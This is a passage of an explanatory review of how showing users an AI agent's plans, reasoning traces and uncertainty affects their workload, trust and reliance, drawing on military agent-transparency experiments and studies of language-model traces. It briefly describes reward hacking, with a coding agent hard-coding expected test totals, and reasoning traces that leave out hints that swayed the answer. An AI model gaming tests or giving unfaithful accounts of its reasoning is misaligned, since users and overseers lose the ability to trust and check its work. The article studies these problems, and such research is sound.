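# The cognitive load of showing users an AI agent's reasoning and uncertainty over time

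## What can an agent show its user, and how is the cost of reading it measured?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions. Most current agents combine a language model, a program that generates text, with tools such as a web browser or command line. People use them to write software, plan trips and analyse data, and the person who set the task normally stays responsible for the result. Designers can help that person check the work by displaying the agent's reasoning, its steps and how sure it is, but reading these displays gradually uses up the person's attention. Researchers first studied this trade-off in people who supervised robots and vehicles, and more recently in users of language-model agents.

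Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add refunds to a billing program, and the agent works on it for an hour. During or after that hour the developer could see any of the following:

- a plan, meaning the steps the agent intends to take, such as reading the billing code, changing one function and running the tests
- a reasoning trace, which is the text the language model produces while working towards an answer, in full or in part
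- an action trace, which is the record of what the agent did: pages opened, commands run, files changed
- a summary at the end, often a few paragraphs on what changed and whether the tests passed
- an uncertainty display, which is any number, wording, colour or graphic for how likely the AI is to be wrong (a percentage is only useful if it is calibrated, so that answers given at 80% are right about 80% of the time)
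- approval prompts, which are requests that the developer allow or refuse an action, such as deleting a file, before the agent takes it.

Coding agents already produce much of this. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes their traces as a mix of tool calls, results and running commentary, often with a summary at the end. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), users have to review an agent's working as well as its output because of reward hacking, where the agent reaches a right output for the wrong reasons. In the billing case, the agent might have made the tests pass by hard-coding the expected totals.

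According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), approving an agent's action properly means judging it as an expert in the task would, while keeping in mind the agent's goal, its plan and everything it has done so far. The paper argues that current interfaces were not designed for that load on working memory.

### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory and attention. The idea comes from educational psychology, where John Sweller first set it out in full in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) reviews how the idea has developed since. Working memory can handle only a few new items at a time, and only briefly. This limit largely disappears with familiar material, because long-term memory supplies it in large ready-made pieces.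 The paper's example is the written word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as one item and a person learning to read has to assemble from squiggles. Load therefore depends on the reader as much as on the text. The developer who wrote the billing program can take in a changed function at a glance, while a new colleague has to work through it line by line.

Sweller and his co-authors separate intrinsic load, which comes from the task itself, from extraneous load, which comes from how someone presents the task. Working out whether to subtract a refund before or after tax is intrinsic load, while scrolling through 400 lines of log to find out which the agent did is extraneous load that a better display could remove.

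Some of the effects that these researchers documented in teaching have fairly obvious counterparts in agent interfaces. Learners have more difficulty when they must combine a diagram with separate text that makes sense only alongside it, and a developer with reasoning in one panel and code changes in another faces a similar task. Repetition also adds effort. Chandler and Sweller found in 1991 that learners did better with a diagram of blood flow alone than with the same diagram plus text stating the same facts, since it takes effort to discover that two sources match. Readers also have to remember information that disappears after a few seconds, like a trace scrolling past. All of this evidence comes from people learning, so applying it to people checking an agent's work is an inference.

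A display can also reduce cognitive load. One line reading "12 tests run, 2 skipped" saves a developer from having to guess or check whether the agent ran the tests. The amount of text is therefore a poor guide to a display's net effect, which has to be measured. Early results with agents are mixed. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports that, in a test with eight people, users answered 93% of questions about an agent's run correctly with a new interface, compared with 80% with an existing dashboard. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who had a verbose list of the agent's steps with summaries in between missed small but important errors. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that more detail about execution can make an agent's behaviour harder to understand.

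### Measuring workload

The standard questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) defines workload as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance, so two people can do the same job equally well with quite different workloads.

After a task, people rate it on six scales from 0 to 100. They then go through all 15 possible pairs of scales and choose from each pair the one that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The procedure in NASA's manual is to multiply each rating by its weight, add up the products and divide by 15. Here are invented ratings from the developer who has just reviewed an hour of the agent's work:

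| Scale | What the person rates | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure they felt | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | How well they think they did, from 0 (good) to 100 (poor) | 30 | 3 | 90 |
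| Effort | How hard they had to work | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | | 15 | 900 |

The workload score is 900 divided by 15, which is 60. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 47. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, of which 29 had compared the unweighted version with the original. Some found the unweighted version more sensitive, some less and some equally sensitive, and she concluded that "it seems you can take your pick". *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues for keeping the weights because they add insight for a reasonable amount of extra effort from participants. A weighted score from one experiment is not comparable with an unweighted score from another.

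The questionnaire has limitations that matter for people who supervise agents. As Hart and Staveland acknowledged, people can rate only what they noticed and still remember, and there is no objective workload to check their ratings against. Hart adds that ratings shift with whatever the person did just beforehand, and that nobody has established a "redline" above which workload is too high. Even dull monitoring with almost nothing to do can produce very high ratings. The questionnaire also has no scale for fatigue, because NASA dropped the one in an earlier version as irrelevant to workload. That may be reasonable for comparing two cockpit tasks, but it's a problem for measuring how four hours of reading traces affects a person.

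Timing also affects the ratings. Sweller and colleagues report that a single rating at the end of a phase is higher than the average of ratings given after each task. For long sessions, researchers can play people a video of their own work and have them rate it in segments. In simulations described in NASA's manual, such ratings correlated highly with ratings from the session itself.

Another approach is to give people a second task at the same time and treat any drop in their performance on it as a sign that the main task is using up their capacity. Park and Brünken (2015), for example, had learners tap a rhythm with one foot. This measures load as it happens, so it doesn't depend on memory. However, the tapping adds load of its own, and a drop in tapping performance doesn't show whether the task or the display caused it, which is what a designer most needs to know.

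Response time is easier to collect, since the software logs it anyway, but it is hard to interpret. A quick approval may mean that the display was clear or that nobody read it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. People spent 10.8 minutes on average when they caught such a defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on repairs, but a designer who treated less time as less load would still have preferred the reviews that failed. Keyboard activity would also have been misleading, because people who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 42.5% for those who didn't.

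Eye tracking continuously records pupil size, blinks, how long the gaze rests on a point and how it jumps. Pupils widen under load in young adults, but van Gerven and colleagues (2004) did not find the same in older ones. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze through smart glasses. Across all the tasks with a hidden defect, people's eyes came to rest fewer times per minute when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But among the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another, their eyes came to rest more times per minute on the task where they fixed it. Heart rate and breathing measures from a watch didn't distinguish fixed defects from missed ones, and neither did people's confidence. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%).

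### Trust and reliance

A workload score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of outcome. Many researchers have used trust, but it is a weaker choice than it looks. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting, checking or overriding the output. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and time. An operator may trust an automatic system and still not switch it on, because that would take more effort than it saves. The reverse seems just as likely with agents. A tired developer may accept code that they don't much trust because checking it is too much work. If so, a display could change reliance solely through the effort of reading it, without affecting scores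 on a trust questionnaire.

People get reliance wrong in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. What designers want is appropriate reliance, where people accept the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong:

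| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Extra information does not reliably prevent it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* cites earlier work in which information from AI systems misled some users and made the bias worse.

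Agreement with the AI is easy to count and says little about any of this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, eight of which reported how often users agreed with the AI. That figure mixes the two cells on the left of the table. Suppose an agent sorts 100 refund requests into valid and invalid and gets 80 of them right, and a clerk then accepts or reverses each decision. The numbers below are invented:

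| | Without a reasoning display | With a reasoning display |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions the clerk accepts (of 80) | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong decisions the clerk accepts (of 20) | 6 | 16 |
| Agreement with the AI | 76% | 90% |
| Final decisions that are right | 84% | 78% |

Agreement rises by 14 points, but accuracy falls by 6 points. The clerk's decisions used to be more accurate than the agent's 80% and are now less accurate. A designer might well report the rise in agreement as a sign that the display had built trust.

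A stricter method has people answer first, then see the AI's answer and decide whether to change theirs. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. These measures exclude cases where the two agreed from the start, which can't be used to assess reliance. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this sequence. The method works poorly for agents because a developer who hands over a task has no first answer to change. Researchers can still plant errors and count how many people catch, or use the simpler test in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) of whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone.

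### Three meanings of "over time"

Any of these measures can change over time, but researchers use "over time" for quite different spans. Within one task, the difficulty is keeping track of the agent's work, since a developer who is an hour in has to remember the plan and compare it with the latest steps. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement fell as the task went on.

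People tire over a session of several hours. They detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor (the vigilance decrement), and after many harmless approval prompts they may start allowing them unread (approval fatigue). Sweller and colleagues discuss evidence that working memory shrinks after sustained effort, although they present this as a new line of research. But people also learn during a session. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing their first-round results. Their alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between, though the last figure comes from only six people.

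Over weeks of use, guidance that helps a beginner becomes redundant as the person learns, and eventually gets in the way. An explanation panel that is useful in the first session could therefore be a nuisance by the second month. Skills can also fade. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described their coding as "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI. There is little evidence about these longer-term effects. Raees and Papangelis found that most studies score each interaction separately and that few look at how reliance develops.

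## What did experiments with people supervising robots and vehicles find?

Much of the early evidence comes from military research in the 2010s. Armed forces wanted one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles, often with a software agent that made plans for the person to accept or reject. This reduced the person's work but also left them less aware of what was happening. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida tried to solve this by displaying the agent's reasoning, and they ran a series of experiments on how much to show. The agents were simulated, and the experiments took place years before people began working with language-model agents.

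### The SAT model

Several of the experiments used the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). The model builds on Mica Endsley's 1995 theory, in which a person first perceives what is around them, then understands what it means, then predicts what will happen next. The model defines a matching level of information about an agent for each of these three steps.

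The table gives an example of each. The level 1 message is invented, and the others are adapted from an experiment in which people sent unmanned vehicles on missions around a military base, as quoted in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017).

| Level | What the operator sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, status and proposed actions | Plan A: send Hawk and Panther to look for the man. |
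| 2 | Its reasons, including the constraints it considered | Hawk is the fastest aircraft. Panther can avoid pedestrians. Both can search in poor visibility. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen | Hawk should arrive first. Panther should move quickly on the base road. |
| 3, with uncertainty | What it doesn't know, and what it assumes instead | The length of the search is uncertain. The agent assumes a short one. |

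Graphics can also show much of this information. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which a proposed route is a dashed line that turns solid once the operator confirms it. Larger icons can mark the vehicles that would arrive soonest, and fainter icons can mark those with the wrong equipment, so the operator can see at a glance why the agent didn't choose the nearest vehicle. A grid of blocks can show how much fuel a plan would use and whether it would draw on the reserve.

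An operator doesn't always need all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its likely result may be enough. Chen and her co-authors expected workload to rise with each level because there would be more to read, although an agent that calculated the likely outcomes could save the operator some effort. They did not expect trust to always rise, since operators who could see that an agent was unreliable should trust it less.

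### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as an alternative, which was sometimes better. People had to weigh the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities against what the commander wanted. They used one of three displays. The first showed only the plans, the second added the agent's reasons, and the third also showed what the agent was unsure of, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

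These are the results as Bhaskara reports them, with the first row worked out from the differences she gives:

| Display | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

This is the best result for a full display in the early experiments. People didn't also reject more of the right recommendations, so the uncertainty messages hadn't simply made them more suspicious. Decision times and NASA-TLX workload scores were about the same with all three displays. People trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the plans alone.

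The Hawk and Panther messages come from a similar experiment by Stowers and colleagues. The first display gave reasons, the second added predicted outcomes, and the third also added uncertainty. People accepted correct recommendations most often with the third display but rated it the least usable. Bhaskara points out that the researchers did not report whether these differences were statistically significant. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), the paper on the experiment, says only that usability "appeared to decrease". In *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (2017), a later paper on two studies, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues concluded that transparency helped performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty could harm usability and trust.

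### Watching a robot

In other experiments, people had no plan to choose and only had to know what the agent was doing. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) asked 45 students to follow a small simulated ground robot on a map as it traveled with a squad of soldiers, and to answer questions about it. One group saw the robot's current status, another also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, and a third saw its predicted status and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload. Trust rose over the session only in the group that saw the areas that would help or hinder the robot but not the predictions.

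Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) tested four displays with the same robot and did find an effect. According to Bhaskara, people who saw the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes understood its reasoning better, predicted its actions better and trusted it more than those who saw only the reasons. When the display also showed uncertainty, people's scores did not differ significantly from those of any other group.

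Bhaskara takes this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm people. That's possible, but the evidence is thin. Scores with uncertainty did not differ significantly from those without it either, so the experiment can't show that uncertainty did any harm.

### The convoy experiments

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest case of a fuller display making things worse. Sixty people, mostly students, each supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city in three missions of about half an hour each. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a route change six times per mission and was wrong in six of the 18 cases. People could catch the errors by reading messages from their commander, some of which said a danger on the original route had cleared. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions.

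Each of the three groups had 20 people. One group saw only the suggestion to change route. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago the report had come in.

| | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right decisions overall (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
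| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability (8 to 56) | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 74.8 | 79.8 | 72.5 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 49.3 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions when they were given no reason, but about a fifth when they were given one. Adding the time of the report undid most of that improvement. These differences were statistically significant. The groups differed less in how many decisions they got right overall, and on that measure the difference between the two groups given reasons could well be due to chance.

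People made their best decisions with the display they rated lowest for usability. They also trusted the agent least with that display, though the difference was statistically significant only against the fullest display. Wright and her co-authors think people who saw only the agent's reason stayed more critical of the agent, which would also explain why they rejected slightly more of its correct suggestions.

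Of the researchers' two explanations for why decisions were worse when people saw the time of a report, ambiguity seems more plausible than people becoming overwhelmed, because the time added only about five words. If a report of fog is four hours old, the fog may have cleared, and nothing in the agent's message helped people decide whether it had. A second experiment also gave people information about the alternative route. This time the agent's reasons had little effect on how many wrong suggestions people accepted, but showing the time of the report again seemed to go with worse and quicker decisions. Not everyone had trouble with it. In the first experiment, 12 people made all 18 decisions correctly, and six of them had the fullest display.

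An earlier pair of experiments from the same group, which Bhaskara also reviews, had people guide a team of soldiers while saving resources. In the second, people who saw a forecast of how each route would affect supplies used more fuel than people who saw only the agent's reasons, although battery use didn't differ. So extra information made some results worse in two quite different tasks, but that information was a time in one task and a forecast in the other. In Mercado's experiment, the fullest display added uncertainty and helped. Because "high transparency" meant something different in each experiment, it's hard to say how much information is too much.

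### Why didn't reported workload rise?

Mercado, Selkowitz and Wright all measured workload with the NASA-TLX, and none of them found the rise that Chen and her co-authors had expected. Reading an agent's reasoning may still take extra effort, because the convoy experiment suggests several other explanations for these results.

People had very little to read. The agent's longest type of message had about 15 words, so 18 of them come to about 270 words over the whole session. The messages always appeared in the same corner of the screen. The simulation also paused from when people acknowledged a suggestion until they made their choice, so reading didn't take time away from watching the camera feeds.

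The rest of the job was demanding enough to hide a small increase. All three groups rated mental demand above 70 out of 100. Participants gave ratings only once, after all three missions, and each person saw only one display, so they had nothing to compare it with. The researchers calculated that groups of 20 gave them an 83% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one.

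The questionnaire may also not be sensitive enough. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, compared it with physical measures on the same convoy task. NASA-TLX scores fell slightly as people saw more of the agent's reasoning, but the physical measures did not match this pattern. They concluded that the ambiguous information in the fullest display had made people work harder.

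The eye-tracking data in the 2017 report make that conclusion look uncertain. Pupils were widest in the group with no reasons, which suggests that group had the highest load. But people's eyes paused longest on each point in the group with reasons alone, and paused most often in the group with the fullest display. None of these differences was significant, and only 36 of the 60 people had complete eye data. In *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, Fallon, Blaha and colleagues (2019) still thought that extra information might raise workload, and proposed a different way to measure it.

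Another, more encouraging explanation is that a reason saves people the effort of working out from the map and the commander's messages why the agent wants to change route. The best evidence for this comes from a later and larger experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). In it, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles on 200 missions, half with a basic display and half with a fuller one. They had to compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, give each factor the right weight and adjust for conditions such as rain. An automated adviser was right 75% of the time. The fuller display showed how the adviser had done its calculations and how the weather and other conditions would affect each vehicle. With it, the students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported lower workload.

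The fuller display did part of the students' work for them. A long explanation that doesn't reduce people's work might have the opposite effect.

### Supervising more than one agent

Wright and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which workload rose and situation awareness fell when one person had to manage more robots. Bhaskara adds that people in this position may start to rely too much on the automation or lose their own skills.

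RoboLeader was an attempt to solve this problem. The operator dealt with one agent, which commanded the other robots. A coordinating agent like this gives the operator fewer things to watch but less direct contact with what the robots are doing. In several studies, RoboLeader reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but its effects on performance were less consistent. In a 2010 experiment, people finished their missions faster with RoboLeader but were no better at spotting targets. In a 2013 experiment, giving RoboLeader more autonomy did not always help, and some people performed worse when it had the most autonomy.

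None of the transparency experiments above varied both the number of agents and the amount of reasoning shown. Testing both would matter because someone supervising more agents has less time to read each one's reasoning. In the convoy experiment, the agent made a suggestion about once every five minutes. At that rate, someone supervising ten such agents separately would get a suggestion about every 30 seconds, each with its own reasons to read while events continued.

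### Later experiments and reviews

More recent work has mostly confirmed that showing reasoning helps people make better decisions, but it doesn't always help them reject bad advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues in which fuller displays made people more likely to agree with the automation in general. People also got better at telling good advice from bad, but most of the improvement came from accepting more good advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparency rejected less of the wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment that varied the automation's reliability, people with the fuller display rejected more bad advice when reliability was low but not when it was high, possibly because people stopped checking the explanation closely when the automation was usually right.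 This is worrying for reliable agents, since their users have the least reason to check.

The 2024 experiment also tested labels describing the automation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, workload or trust.

Most of the people in these experiments were students, but the findings seem to apply to at least one group of professionals. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with a system that steers away from collisions and shallow water (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and performance in this kind of task, but not mental workload.

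It may also be possible to explain an agent without adding anything to the screen. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people a simplified collision-avoidance task with an imperfect decision aid. Explaining beforehand which factors the aid considered made people follow its advice more often, and they performed better. People read this kind of explanation once, before they get tired, but it doesn't explain why the aid made a particular recommendation.

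Reviewers disagree about the overall findings. In 2017 Bhaskara found five relevant studies and concluded that giving reasons generally improved performance without affecting workload or response time, but that results on trust and usability were inconsistent. Chen had co-written at least four of the five, so the studies were hardly independent. Later reviews covered more studies, including a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* summarises these later reviews as showing that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without taking more time or effort.

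Rajabiyazdi is much more sceptical in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, which pooled ten studies and found no firm evidence that transparency improves performance on average. The abstract of a talk by Rajabiyazdi, published by the Toronto human-computer interaction group TorCHI, reports that different versions of transparency have produced contradictory results even in similar settings.

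These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Some displays clearly helped in some tasks, as Mercado's did, but the same experiments give good reason to doubt that "more transparency" has a typical effect. An average across ten studies may well combine the effects of showing reasons, forecasts, times and uncertainty messages. The more useful finding for designers is that the value of showing a reason depends on what else people can see. In the convoy experiments, reasons prevented many wrong acceptances when people had no information about the alternative route, but made little difference when they had it.

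### What carries over to language-model agents

The researchers decided in advance when the agent would be wrong, and in most of the experiments people had only to accept or reject a suggestion. The agent in the convoy experiment was wrong a third of the time, so people had regular reminders to check. A coding agent may work for an hour, produce thousands of words and make a single mistake that nobody planned. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the effort of following a coding agent's work from the finding that 270 words of messages had no effect on workload.

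In Mercado's experiment, the information the agent gave to support its recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so people could find the error by reading carefully. But a language model's reasoning trace may contain mistakes or leave out what led to the answer, so reading it carefully could make a wrong answer more convincing.

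## Does reading a language model's reasoning help people judge its answers?

In the military experiments, researchers wrote out the agent's reasoning so that the operator could read it. A language model's reasoning trace is meant to help the model, which solves hard problems more accurately when it works in steps. Nobody edits the trace for a reader. It can run to thousands of words, and the model often tries an approach, drops it and starts again.

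If a developer asks the billing agent why a refund total is off by one cent, the agent might spend several paragraphs of its trace attributing the discrepancy to the tax rate before it finds a rounding error. An explanation written for the developer would start with the rounding error.

Many products therefore show users something other than the traces. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give users what seem to be summaries. A model can also explain its answer afterwards, giving reasons why the answer is correct but not necessarily describing how it reached it. Some people do want to see the traces. Eight of the nine users surveyed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) said they review them sometimes or often. The researchers deliberately chose people who knew these models well, though,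 so ordinary users may be less interested.

### Does the trace show what led to the answer?

A trace is faithful if it reports what influenced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful trace should mention the hint.

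Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. For hints in which the user suggested an answer, the overall rate was 53.9%. These figures depend partly on how they are counted. In earlier work on the same cases, Young found that three ways of classifying the traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also cites a study of two older models in which unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

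A keyword search found acknowledgements, such as "I chose C because the user suggested it", in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the final answers. Someone who reads only the answer would therefore usually miss them. A summary might also omit them, even though users need this information.

Another test removes a step from the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that removing a step changed the answer of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. In many general-purpose models the answer hardly ever changed, which suggests that those models mostly didn't rely on the written steps. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested in both studies, and the results varied too much between models to assume that a new model's traces are faithful or unfaithful.

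Faithfulness, or how accurately the trace reflects the way the model reached its answer, matters more when readers can't check the steps and instead treat the trace as evidence that the model was careful. If readers can check a calculation, they can tell whether it is valid however the model really arrived at it.

### The effort of reading a trace

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) measured this effort in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They showed people five questions about which events happened at the same time, each with an answer and some reasoning. One group of 25 saw raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Three other groups of 25 saw, respectively, summaries of under 100 words, explanations written afterwards, and correct reasoning that a program had assembled from the source text.

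| Average rating | Raw trace | Summary | Explanation written afterwards | Reasoning from a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |

The first two rows are NASA-TLX measures, scored on a much shorter scale than the usual 0 to 100. The difference between raw traces and summaries is large, but the groups were small. The paper labels its figures as medians, although values such as 4.65 look more like means. It reports significance tests only for the comparison between raw traces and the program's reasoning, where the differences in load were significant.

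This effect on workload is still much clearer than any in the military experiments, where people had far less to read. However, the participants only rated the text and didn't have to decide whether an answer was right, so the experiment shows that summaries are easier to read but not whether they help people catch mistakes.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four smaller models on each type of text. Three of them answered most accurately after training on the raw traces, which people had found the hardest to follow. This suggests that text can be useful for training a model even when it is a poor explanation for people.

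### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

The person who gives an agent a task often knows things the agent doesn't. For example, a developer may remember that one large customer has its own refund agreement. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how showing an AI's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge.

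The 752 participants played hiring managers and decided whether to hire each of 40 candidates, using ten past decisions as a guide. They first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

For the first 20 candidates, both the people and the AI had scores for education and experience. For the last 20, the people also had a score for personality fit, which counted more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this score.

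Some people saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Others also saw brief reasoning with one argument or extensive reasoning with three. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning as a short first-person narrative leading to the decision, which is closer to what products show than the raw trace is.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
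|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, last 20 candidates | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra score | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone did much better with the extra score, but people who saw reasoning gained less from the score and agreed with the AI more. Both differences in the gain were statistically significant. Shortening the reasoning made little difference to how often people agreed with the AI. Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that the reasoning kept people from using their own knowledge.

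That conclusion needs checking, because a group can also gain less if it starts with higher accuracy. For example, if people shown no reasoning went from 60% to 78.2% accuracy and people shown brief reasoning went from 62% to 78.2%, the second group would have gained less but ended with the same accuracy. Final accuracy is the fairer comparison, but the paper shows it only in a chart.

The other figures allow a rough estimate of whether people who saw reasoning finished behind those who saw none. The group with brief reasoning did so only if its head start was under 2.0 points (the difference between 18.2 and 16.2), and the group with extensive reasoning only if its head start was under 3.2 points. With the first 20 candidates, these groups agreed with the AI 1.3 and 2.0 points more often than people who saw no reasoning. If their head starts came only from following more of the AI's advice,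 they were no larger than these differences, and both groups finished behind.

They therefore probably finished behind, by roughly one to three points. The estimate could be wrong if reasoning also helped people reject bad advice early on, or if the groups differed by chance. The harm looks small compared with the 15 points or more that people gained from having the extra score.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

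In the hiring task, people could make a reasonable decision without the AI. Palod and colleagues wanted to know what happens when they can't. They recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to very hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Each person judged eight answers, of which four were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people for each of five displays:

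| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and summaries can make wrong answers harder to detect. People accepted wrong answers about equally often with a trace and with the answer alone, and slightly less often with a summary. They accepted more of the right answers with either a trace or a summary. Traces reduced false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, from 47.3% to 41.9%.

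Only the one-sided argument led people to accept more wrong answers than they did when shown the answer alone. Showing arguments on both sides reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about seven answers in a hundred, but a difference that size could easily be chance with groups this small.

One concern is that a trace people found helpful was not good evidence that the answer was right. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful, and 43.9% of the accepted answers were wrong. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted far fewer answers and judged answers correctly more often.

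Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people. They used difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. People saw an AI's answer alone, or with an explanation of up to 180 words, links to sources, or both. The explanations were ordinary chatbot text, not reasoning traces. These are the percentages of people's final answers that were correct:

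| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

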